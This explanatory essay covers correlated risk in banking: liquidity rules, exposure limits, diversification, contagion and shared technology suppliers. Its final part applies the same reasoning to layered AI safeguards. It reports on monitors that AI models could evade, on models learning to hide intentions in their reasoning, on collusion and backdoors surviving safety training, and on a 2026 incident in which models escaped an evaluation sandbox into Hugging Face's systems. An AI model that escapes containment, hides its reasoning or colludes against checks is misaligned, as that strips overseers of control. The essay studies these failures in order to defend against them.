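Credit Suisse did have to meet the ratio, and it reported figures far above the minimum, with an average of 192% in the third quarter of 2022. Rumours about its health spread that October, and customers withdrew deposits of CHF 138 billion during the fourth quarter. The ratio still averaged 144% for that quarter, and it was about 150% on 14 March 2023. The bank's CET1 capital ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced the bank's sale to UBS. Emergency lending by the Swiss National Bank peaked at CHF 168 billion.

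The Swiss National Bank concluded afterwards that the withdrawals had been larger and faster than the liquidity rules assumed. Cash was also in the wrong places, and in the autumn of 2022 some subsidiaries fell below their liquidity requirements even though the group as a whole met its own throughout. The Basel Committee tells banks to leave a subsidiary's surplus out of the group's ratio if they can't transfer it, but warns that some obstacles to transfers may become visible only under stress.

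A high ratio can be misleading during a run. Suppose a bank has liquid assets of 150 and net outflows of 100, and pays back 50 to lenders. If regulators had assumed that all of those lenders would leave, liquid assets fall to 100 and remaining outflows to 50, so the ratio rises from 150% to 200%. If the 50 instead belonged to households with an assumed run-off rate of 10%, remaining outflows fall only to 95, and the ratio drops to about 105%. The bank has lost the same amount of cash in both cases, so the ratio alone doesn't show how fast money is leaving.

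### Whether borrowing capacity should count

A bank's reserves at the central bank count as liquid assets, but its ability to borrow more from the central bank against loans does not. American officials want to change this. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), discussed the idea in June 2026. *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026) reports that he cited Silicon Valley Bank as evidence that banks can't always sell securities fast enough to cover withdrawals. He also acknowledged that nobody had solved the "stigma problem", in which banks avoid borrowing from the central bank's discount window because it may look like a sign of weakness.

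The Treasury had set out a more detailed version in March. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026), the Treasury wants banks to receive credit, up to a cap, for the amount they could borrow against collateral already at the window. Regulators could set each bank's cap based on how much it has used the window, and adjust the cap in a severe crisis. The Treasury blames the present rules for some of the stigma. Banks use up their own liquid assets before they borrow, so borrowing is a sign of serious trouble. If healthy banks borrowed regularly, a loan would be a much weaker sign of trouble.

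Officials also complain that the rules leave banks less to lend, since safe assets have grown from about 10% of large banks' balance sheets before the 2008 crisis to about 25%. The Treasury called the rules an "inevitable overcorrection", according to Orrick's *Treasury and Fed officials call for bank liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026), and Bowman accused banks of hoarding liquid assets. She also asked whether the rules provide real resilience or only look impressive on paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Urges Fed to Review Effectiveness of Liquidity Rules* (2026). That is a fair question after Credit Suisse, but the bank's failure supports higher run-off rates at least as much as lower requirements.

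Looser liquidity rules may benefit borrowers less than officials expect. The Cato Institute, which favours such rules, points out that the Federal Reserve pays almost 4% interest on banks' reserves, which total about $3 trillion. Banks would therefore still have a good reason to keep those reserves if regulators stopped requiring them to hold so much.

#### How much a cap would allow

The change could be modest or drastic, depending on the cap. Suppose the Federal Reserve would lend the example bank 70% of the value of its loans. If the bank pledged all 800 of its loans at the discount window, it could borrow 560, more than three times its net outflows of 180. If all 560 counted toward the requirement, the bank could meet it without any cash or bonds.

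| Borrowing capacity that counts | Cash and bonds the bank needs | Days they last without the window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 30 |
| Up to 20% of net outflows | 144 | 24 |
| Up to 50% of net outflows | 90 | 15 |
| All of it | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the money leaves at a steady rate, which it did not do at Silicon Valley Bank.

A cap based on past use has some merit, because a bank that occasionally borrows in calm conditions shows that its staff and systems can do it. Such borrowing is weaker evidence that the bank could borrow in a crisis, when its condition might have worsened and its loans might be worth less as collateral.

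#### A source that every bank would share

If all banks replaced some of their bonds with borrowing capacity, they would all depend on one lender in the same week. Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, opposes the discount window reform. *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform* (Koroes, 2026) reported on 20 October that he would call it "unwise" to count unused borrowing capacity.

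The Federal Reserve is a shared source of liquidity, but it creates the money it lends, so unlike a private lender it can't run out of dollars when many banks ask at once. Banks that hold government bonds also depend on the Federal Reserve to some extent. In March 2020 so many investors tried to sell US government bonds that trading in them became difficult, and the Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of them within a few weeks.

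The greater danger is that a bank could lose access just when it needed the money. Hill described how this might happen, according to regreport.info's *Weak banks can survive, FDIC #2 indicates, if regulators use restraint, insights* (2024). A Home Loan Bank stops lending to a weak bank. The weak bank's supervisor then lowers its rating, and the Federal Reserve moves it to a less favourable lending programme. Its auditor decides that the bank can no longer hold its bonds to maturity, so the bank has to recognise the losses on them. Its capital plunges, the auditor publicly doubts its survival, and depositors flee. The bank could have counted a private lender, a central bank and a capital buffer as separate resources, but losing the first would have weakened the other two.

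Cash and short-term government bonds are less exposed to such a sequence, because their owner can spend or sell them without a lender's approval. This is a good reason to keep any cap low. Basing the credit on what a bank could borrow under the less favourable programme would also help.

Relying more on the Home Loan Banks would not solve the problem, because they have to raise the money they lend from investors and would find it harder than a central bank to meet a sudden demand from many members. Even so, the Federal Reserve's new principles for supervisors favoured Home Loan Bank funding over preparing to use the discount window, as *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reported in January 2026. Work on the practical obstacles to using the window looks more useful. In September Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, outlined efforts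 to modernise it, including coordination with the Home Loan Banks, as *Fed's Jefferson* (Campbell, 2026) reported. Faster transfers of collateral between the two lenders would address one of the delays that Silicon Valley Bank faced.

Regulators could also require banks to keep collateral at the discount window in addition to their liquid assets, and they considered such a requirement in 2024. Bowman, then a governor, called it a radical shift with possible unintended consequences, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman skeptical of creating collateral requirement for discount window* (2024). It would have given banks a second source of cash without reducing the first, whereas under the present plan, preparation at the window would replace some of the bonds. It would require more staff time and collateral from banks, but it is the better protection if the main worry is a run like the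 one in March 2023.

By mid-October 2026 a change to the US liquidity coverage ratio was imminent and would probably include the discount window, according to *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026). *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) listed 16 regulatory developments on 27 November, but no such proposal was among them. The FDIC has studied individual transactions at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in 2023, and said in March that it would publish some findings, according to *FDIC’s Hill outlines policy proposals on stablecoin insurance, bank failures* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Transaction records could show which depositors left first and how quickly others followed. Regulators need to know this before they can set better run-off rates.

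## Limiting exposure to one counterparty or supplier

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money almost as if they were one depositor. A bank's loans can be similarly vulnerable if most of them depend on one borrower, or on several who would fail together. The formula for capital requirements does not account for this because it applies only to pools of many small loans. Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl (2023) point out in *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* that such concentrated lending has contributed to many large bank failures.

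### The 25% limit

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* limits how much a bank may have at stake with one counterparty, meaning anyone whose failure to pay would cost the bank money. The rule took effect in 2019 and has several thresholds, all measured against Tier 1 capital, which is 60 for the example bank.

| Exposure to one counterparty or connected group | Share of Tier 1 capital | Amount for the example bank |
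|---|---|---|
| The bank must look for economic links to its other borrowers | above 5% | 3 |
| The bank must report the exposure | 10% or more | 6 |
| Limit between two banks of global importance | 15% | 9, if it were one of them |
| General limit | 25% | 15 |

A bank must also report its 20 largest exposures, whatever their size.

Loans count at their full value, without the risk factors used for capital requirements, so the lending limit is the same for a very safe company as for a risky one. Unused credit lines count for at least 10% of their amount. If an insurer guarantees part of a loan, that part counts as exposure to the insurer instead of the borrower. For example, if the example bank lends 20 to a builder and an insurer guarantees 8 of it, the bank has an exposure of 12 to the builder and 8 to the insurer, plus anything else the insurer owes it. The bank can therefore shift exposure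 to the insurer only up to the limit on the insurer.

The rule is equally strict about funds whose holdings the bank can't identify. If a bank puts more than 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital into such a fund, it must assign the investment to an "unknown client". All such investments count as exposures to this one client, and together they may not exceed 25% of Tier 1 capital. Similarly, an engineer who knows nothing about how two layers depend on each other has to assume the worst.

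The limit ensures that the bank can survive one total loss. It does much less against several.

| Counterparties at the limit that fail | Capital left | New limit per counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 15 |
| 1 | 45 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Four failures would use up all of the bank's capital, but the bank is in serious trouble after two, because its capital has fallen to 30, below the minimum requirement. Even one failure causes difficulty because the limit falls with the bank's capital. Three remaining loans of 15 would each exceed the new limit of 11.25, and the bank would have to reduce them or raise capital just after a large loss.

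If each of the four borrowers independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, all four fail in the same year once in 100 million years. If a recession that ruins all four comes once in 1,000 years, the bank loses its entire capital at least that often. The limit is 15 in both cases.

### Which counterparties count as one

The Basel rule contains a test for correlated failure. A bank must add up its exposures to counterparties that would very likely fail if one of them failed, and apply the limit to the total. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014), which set out the rule, describes such counterparties as interdependent and likely to fail simultaneously.

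One reason for a bank to group counterparties is that one controls another. If one company holds more than half of the votes in another, the bank must treat it as having control. The bank must also consider shareholder agreements, the power to appoint directors and other influence over management. A parent company in trouble is likely to take money out of its subsidiary, which weakens both.

The other ground is economic dependence. The bank has to consider, among other things, whether

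- one company gets at least half of its income from the other, or spends at least half of its budget there;
- one has guaranteed so much of the other's debt that paying would probably ruin it;
- one sells much of its output to the other and could not easily find new customers;
- both would repay their loans from the same source of income and have no other;
- both borrow mainly from the same lender and could not replace it.

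Suppose the example bank lends 9 to a car manufacturer and 8 to a company that makes dashboards for it. Each loan is well below the limit of 15. But if the dashboard maker has no other large customer, the two loans count as one exposure of 17, which is over the limit. The bank may keep them separate if it can convince its supervisor that the dashboard maker would find other buyers soon enough.

In terms of the formula for two layers, the bank must assume a correlation of 1 between connected borrowers and may ignore any correlation between the rest. This is crude, but the bank doesn't have to estimate how often borrowers have defaulted together, which few banks could do reliably. However, the result depends heavily on whether two borrowers count as connected. Four builders in one city may all fail when house prices drop, but if none depends on another or on a common customer, the bank would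 probably treat them as four separate counterparties. Supervisors deal with concentration in one industry or region separately, when they review each bank, and no common limit applies.

Banks also differ on which counterparties they treat as connected. Pozdyshev and colleagues interviewed ten supervisory authorities, some of which knew of counterparties that one bank treated as connected and another did not. Most of the authorities said they had little capacity to challenge a bank's decisions, since a large bank combines huge numbers of individual exposures and supplies the evidence itself. Several are considering or developing software to compare the groups declared by different banks. That would be an easy way to find doubtful cases, because two banks that disagree about the same pair of companies can't both be right unless their loans differ in some relevant way.

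### Exemptions and hidden positions

The main exemption is for governments and central banks. The example bank could put all 200 of its liquid assets into one government's bonds, more than three times its capital. A limit of 15 would be hard to reconcile with the liquidity rules, which encourage banks to hold these bonds. But the exemption leaves banks exposed to their own government. Banks also need not treat two companies as connected just because both depend on the same government.

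To avoid disrupting payments, the rule also exempts loans between banks that last less than a day. It exempts exposures from clearing at approved clearing houses too. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and pays if one of them defaults. This makes it safer to trade with strangers, but it also means that many banks depend on the same institution. Banks must still report their large exempt exposures, except for the loans that last less than a day.

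A limit on each bank's exposure to a client also doesn't account for what the client has borrowed elsewhere. Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's fortune, placed large bets on a few technology shares through total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank pays the client any gains on a share and collects any losses, and the client puts down collateral. Archegos had swaps with several banks, none of which knew the size of its positions with the others. In March 2021 the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost money on the same few shares. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. According to Pozdyshev and colleagues, it had taken too little collateral and ignored repeated breaches of its limits. Stricter enforcement would have reduced its loss, but only someone with access to every bank's records could have seen the size of the whole position.

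### When diversification makes banks alike

A bank that obeys a limit on lending to any one borrower spreads its loans over more borrowers, which makes it safer. But if every bank diversifies in the same way, they all end up with similar loans. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification can make each bank less likely to fail while making it more likely that banks fail together.

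Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to hotels. The return on each kind of loan is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its return is below 10. Each bank then fails 10% of the time, and both fail together 1% of the time. Suppose the banks then swap half their loans, so that each earns the average of the two returns. If farm loans return 5 and hotel loans return 40, each bank earns 22.5 and survives, although the farm bank would have failed without the swap. If hotel loans return only 12, each bank earns 8.5 and both fail, although the hotel bank would have survived without the swap.

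The chances for smaller swaps follow from the same assumptions. In the last column, one bank failing has a cost of 1 and both failing has a cost of 10, because other banks can take over the business of one failed bank more easily than the business of two.

| Share of loans each bank swaps | A given bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 1% | 0.28 |
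| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.20 |

Each bank would choose to swap half its loans, which cuts its own chance of failure to 2%. Swapping a quarter is better for the system as a whole, because it gives most of the protection with a third fewer joint failures than swapping half. Swapping half would be best if a joint failure cost only twice as much as a single one, while swapping 10% would be the best choice in the table if it cost 50 times as much. Wagner concluded that when joint failures are costly enough, the best degree of diversification can be arbitrarily low.

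Diversification can still be worthwhile despite this result. In this example, the full swap reduces the average number of failures from 0.2 to 0.04, and it is worse than no swap only if a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one. Nobody knows the true ratio, which surely depends on how large the banks are and how many others remain.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines the conflict between what is best for each bank and what is best for the system. Banks could ease this conflict by diversifying differently from one another. With four independent kinds of loan, one bank could split its lending between farms and hotels, and another between shipping and software. If each bank failed 2% of the time, both would fail together only 0.04% of the time. In practice, few kinds of loan have independent returns,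 and a recession can hurt all four. A regulator would also have to persuade banks to avoid lending that each finds attractive.

The large-exposures rule does not address this problem and may slightly worsen it. If a local bank has to cut its lending to a local employer from 30 to 15, it may lend the other 15 to national companies that every other bank already lends to.

### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

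Banks also lend to each other, so the failure of one can cause losses at others. Economists long disagreed about whether more links between banks make this worse. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that it depends on the size of the loss.

In their model, every bank has some spare cash after paying its depositors and other senior creditors, whom it must pay before it repays other banks. One bank then suffers a loss. It uses up its own spare cash and passes the rest of the loss to the banks that lent to it, which do the same in turn. The critical size of loss is

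$$\epsilon^* = n\,(a - v)$$

where $n$ is the number of banks, $a$ is what each earns in a normal period, and $v$ is what it owes its senior creditors. The threshold is simply all the spare cash in the system.

Suppose ten banks each have spare cash of 5, so the threshold is 50, and each owes other banks 60 in total. How many default depends on who lent to whom.

| Arrangement | Defaults after a loss of 38 | Defaults after a loss of 60 |
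|---|---|---|
| Ring, in which each bank borrows from one other | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank borrows equally from all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of 38, the first bank absorbs 5 and passes on 33. If nine lenders share this, each loses less than 4 and survives. In the ring, one lender takes the whole 33, fails, and passes on 28, and so on until the loss is small enough for a bank to absorb. With a loss of 60, nine lenders would each lose about 6, more than they have, so every bank defaults. The two separate groups do better because the loss can't leave the first group. That group's banks together have 25 in spare cash, and the depositors of the bank that suffered the loss bear the other 35.

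So separation protects the other banks partly at the expense of depositors, or of whoever insures them. It also does worse than full linkage when the loss is small. Acemoglu and colleagues found that if several banks suffer losses at once, the threshold for each loss is the total spare cash divided by the number of banks hit, which would be 25 for two banks in the example. A shared cause that hits several banks can therefore make a network spread failure when it would have spread a single bank's loss harmlessly, even if no one loss is unusually large.

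In the model's main version, all banks are the same size and a bank in trouble gets nothing for its long-term investments. When banks can sell part of those investments for a reasonable price, the change from safe to dangerous is more gradual. The model also leaves out the similarity between banks' loans that concerned Wagner. Caiazzo and Zazzaro (2023), in *Bank Diversity and Financial Contagion*, combined the two and found that holding common assets makes a banking system more vulnerable to a shock at one bank.

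Acemoglu and colleagues find that increasing all loans between banks by the same proportion always makes the system more fragile. A limit that leads banks to lend less to each other therefore helps whatever the size of the loss. If banks instead lend the same total but divide it among more partners, the limit helps against small losses but may do harm when a loss is large. The 15% limit on exposures between the most important banks allows either response.

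### Suppliers whose failure stops many firms

A bank can also depend on a company that owes it nothing. If its cloud provider stops working, the bank may be unable to make payments even if it loses no assets. The large-exposures rule would not capture this dependence, since it measures what a bank could lose on its claims.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which many organisations use to detect attacks on their computers. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20, and Windows computers that received it crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated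 that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software was itself a safeguard, and a backup computer that also ran it gave no protection, because the same update could crash both machines. The update affected less than 1% of Windows computers, so a regulator who looked only at market share would have considered CrowdStrike unimportant. The company later began releasing such updates in stages, which limits how many customers a mistake can reach before someone notices it.

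On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud service had an outage in its data centres in northern Virginia that took about 15 hours to resolve fully. It affected customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among others. Downdetector, a website where users report such problems, received more than 17 million reports. By Amazon's account, redundancy contributed to the failure. Three independent copies of a program kept the address list for an important database up to date. One copy ran slowly and replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no address.

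A single bank can do little about how many other banks use its supplier, and it has little reason to try. Suppose ten banks can choose between two suppliers, each of which is down on 1% of days, independently of the other.

| Arrangement | A given bank is down | All ten are down |
|---|---|---|
| All ten use one supplier | 1% | 1% |
| Five use each supplier | 1% | 0.01% |
| Every bank can switch at once to the other supplier | 0.01% | 0.01% |

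Switching from the first arrangement to the second makes joint outages a hundred times rarer, but no bank will pay for the change because it doesn't make any individual bank more reliable. The third arrangement helps everyone but costs the most, because each bank has to keep its programs and data ready at both suppliers. It also requires software to detect a failure and switch suppliers, and that software may itself fail.

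### Rules for critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before they rely on a supplier for an important function, they must consider how hard it would be to replace and whether they already depend on it too much. They also need a plan for leaving the supplier. European authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and fine them for failing to cooperate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using one of these suppliers.

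Britain's rules for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then report serious incidents to the financial regulators and test how well it can withstand disruption. A year after the rules took effect, however, the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to do so.

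Neither regime sets a numerical limit. A bank may run all its important services on one cloud provider, and so may every other bank in the country, as long as each has assessed the risk and planned for it. One practical reason is that a bank can cut a loan from 30 to 15 in an afternoon, but moving half of a payment system may take years and leave two halves that both have to work. Another is that it is unclear what to count, since measuring by spending, computers or customers would give different results.

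Britain's separate rules on operational resilience come closest to a limit, which is measured in time. Each bank must decide how long an important service, such as payments, could be out of action before the outage caused intolerable harm, and show that it can restore the service within that time in a severe but plausible disruption. A time limit avoids the question of what share to count, and a bank can test whether it meets the limit by switching a supplier off. But each bank sets its own limit and plans for its own recovery, so if a hundred banks all plan to move to the same alternative supplier on the same day, that supplier may not have room for them.

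### Many firms using the same AI models

A shared AI model can do harm without an outage. If many banks use the same model to judge borrowers and the model underestimates the risk of one industry, all of them will lend too much to that industry. They will then hold similar loans, as in Wagner's example, even though they didn't choose to diversify.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect the supply of AI to become concentrated. AI companies need computing power, skilled staff and data, which are all scarce and favour the largest firms, so a few vendors may end up supplying most of the financial system. If supervisors use the same models, they may not notice the resulting weaknesses until a crisis has begun. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to run several models from different vendors, trained on different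 data. This advice is sensible, but language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the authorities would have to test how far the models' errors overlap.

There is some evidence that AI suppliers are becoming more concentrated. In a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 75% of firms already used AI. The three outside model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. Mentions don't measure how important a supplier's models were, and many uses of AI were minor. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk in the same way.

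In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined how authorities monitor financial firms' dependence on AI suppliers. Most authorities were still at an early stage and lacked consistent data on which firms used which suppliers and for what. Even complete data on suppliers would not show how similarly the models behave under stress.

In a 2025 experiment, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game previously used to study herding, the tendency to ignore one's own information and copy others. The models herded less than people and relied more on their private information, though instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd. Less copying should mean fewer price bubbles caused by herding. But traders who use the same model can still sell the same shares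 at the same moment without watching each other, if the model responds to news in the same way for each of them. A test for copying would not detect this.

Banks could count their AI suppliers better by adapting the Basel test for connected borrowers. A bank that buys a fraud filter from one vendor and a credit model from another could ask whether both depend on something that neither could quickly replace. If both vendors built their products on the same company's language model, the bank would count them as one supplier. DORA's registers already have to cover important subcontractors, so European authorities could compare the registers across banks and find models that many firms use without knowing it.

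## Applying the method to the safeguards of an AI system

A bank that counts its AI suppliers may find that two of its safeguards run on the same language model. Developers of these models have a similar problem, because they increasingly use AI models to guard other AI models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains how the company's reliance on each safeguard changes between training and use. While a model is in training, OpenAI can't yet be confident that it will behave as intended, so it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Once employees and customers use the model, OpenAI relies more on alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend, and on controls in the surrounding system.

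### What the layers share

The table lists the layers that a developer of advanced models typically relies on. The last column gives dependencies to look for, though a particular company may have removed some of them.

| Layer | Task | What it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training for safe behaviour | Make the model unlikely to attempt harm | Base model, training data, written policy |
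| Input and output classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | Base model, training data, written policy |
| Monitoring | Detect harmful actions as they happen | The monitored model's own reasoning, other AI models, servers |
| Restricted access and tools | Limit who uses the model and what it can do | Account and permission systems, staff |
| Containment | Keep the model away from outside systems | Servers, network settings, outside contractors |
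| Incident response | Stop the model and limit the damage | The monitors' alerts, staff on call |

Eslamimehr warns that layers fail together if they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. A shared policy document is easy to overlook. Some developers train a model with feedback from a second model that follows written rules, called a constitution. Some also train classifiers from such a document. If a developer uses the same document for both and it omits a kind of harm, the model is more likely to help with that harm and the classifier is more likely to let the answer through.

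Monitoring depends on AI models at almost every stage. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI first uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record and decide whether a person should see it.

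If each of these three stages sees only what the previous one passes on, a single miss is enough for a problem to escape notice, so the stages don't work as three separate layers. If each stage passes on 90% of the real problems it sees, the three together catch only 73%. Three separate monitors that each caught 90% and failed independently would catch 99.9%, though they would raise more false alarms and cost more. OpenAI's system already adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

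Training can also damage monitoring. Reviewers look for signs of misconduct in the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out its intentions without giving them up. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders used in training.

A more capable model can weaken several layers at once. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities rise, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A model that is better at finding software flaws is also harder to contain. The layers may become even less independent, since OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

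### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques showed how much independence matters. In a study published in July 2026, they also compared seven real alignment techniques to see how far the techniques share weaknesses.

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and developers train it to produce outputs that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written rules.
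- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it.
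- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined results.

Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions.

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
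- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models begin early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat checks that rely on one of them watching another.
- **Spread:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
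- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table of their results below, "yes" means that the technique is prone to fail under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
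| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

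The three cheapest techniques may all fail under the same five conditions, and they differ only in that human feedback is not prone to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared method, in which developers first train a model on large amounts of data and then adjust its behaviour with feedback. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent safeguards would give it.

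Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence of such joint failure. Hubinger and colleagues studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that makes the model misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove the backdoor.

#### The complementary pair

Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Debate may expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering should keep working if debaters collude or if a model becomes too capable for a human judge to follow.

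Dung and Mai say in their discussion that representation engineering is not prone to the generalisation problem, but in their table and detailed analysis they classify both it and debate as prone to it. The two techniques therefore share a known weakness, which is the most common one in the table, since only Scientist AI avoids it. If unsafe generalisation defeats both techniques, some risk will remain however much debates or probes improve.

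It is also uncertain whether the two techniques can work together. Developers can apply representation engineering to existing models with few resources, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

#### Where the table and the text disagree

Two other techniques look better in the table than in the text. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The text's conclusion is also that capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear.

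The differences between the table and the text affect one of the recommendations. Dung and Mai favour research on Scientist AI and iterated amplification because they have the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four in the text, and it is also expensive. The case for Scientist AI is stronger, although such a system would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could accept lower capability more easily than competing companies could.

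Every entry in the table is a judgement, and Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition, so two yeses in the same column don't show how often those two techniques would fail together.

The analysis is also limited to training and design, and leaves out monitoring and other controls meant to limit harm from a model that is not fully aligned. Dung and Mai consider such controls promising because they work so differently from training and design.

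### Replacing one of three layers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a different kind of layer can help. Suppose that a developer protects against harmful requests with three layers built on the same base model: the model's own safety training, a classifier and a monitor. On 1% of harmful requests, a blind spot in the base model defeats all three. On the rest they fail independently, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5%. By the common-cause formula, the chance that all three fail is

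$$0.01 + 0.99 \times (0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.05) = 0.0102$$

or about 102 in every 10,000 harmful requests.

The developer now replaces the monitor with a fixed rule that withholds a dangerous tool from anyone without approved access. The rule fails 10% of the time, twice as often as the monitor did outside the blind spot. But it does not use the model, so suppose that it also fails only 10% of the time on requests that exploit the blind spot. The chance that all three layers fail is then

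$$0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times (0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.1) = 0.0015$$

This is about a seventh of the earlier figure, even though the new layer does worse in its own tests. An analyst who multiplied the ordinary failure rates would get 2.5 joint failures per 10,000 requests before the change and 5 after, and conclude that the replacement had doubled the risk.

The benefit depends on how often the new rule fails when the other two layers have already failed because of the blind spot. It could fail more than 10% of the time in those cases, because people skilled enough to find the blind spot may also be better at getting access they shouldn't have.

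| Chance that the new rule fails on blind-spot requests | Joint failures per 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 |
| 30% | 35 |
| 50% | 55 |
| 100% | 105 |

No developer has published the two most important inputs, which are how often the shared blind spot occurs and how often the new layer fails in those cases. The ordinary failure rates are easier to estimate because each layer can be tested separately, but they also change with the requests that attackers choose.

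Published tests of models can't replace testing the safeguards together. Eslamimehr sent 84 cases to each of ten models and found little compliance with harmful requests. That study tested only one layer, the models' own responses, with one answer per prompt and no tools. Even if all 84 cases had been harmful and a model had refused every one, that would only support a failure rate below about 3.6%. The shared cause in the example is rarer than that, yet it accounts for almost all of the risk.

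### Shared causes in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated evaluation and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The campaign involved four accounts on four outside services.

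Safety training probably couldn't have made up for the failed containment, because a test of hacking skill asks the model to attack something. The test also measures the skill a model needs to escape. A developer who counted safety training and containment as separate layers in such a test would have overestimated the protection.

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent permissions and extended its monitoring to more tool use, according to Help Net Security. The first two changes reduce what the layers have in common, and the third adds protection where there had been little or none.

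#### One contractor and several customers

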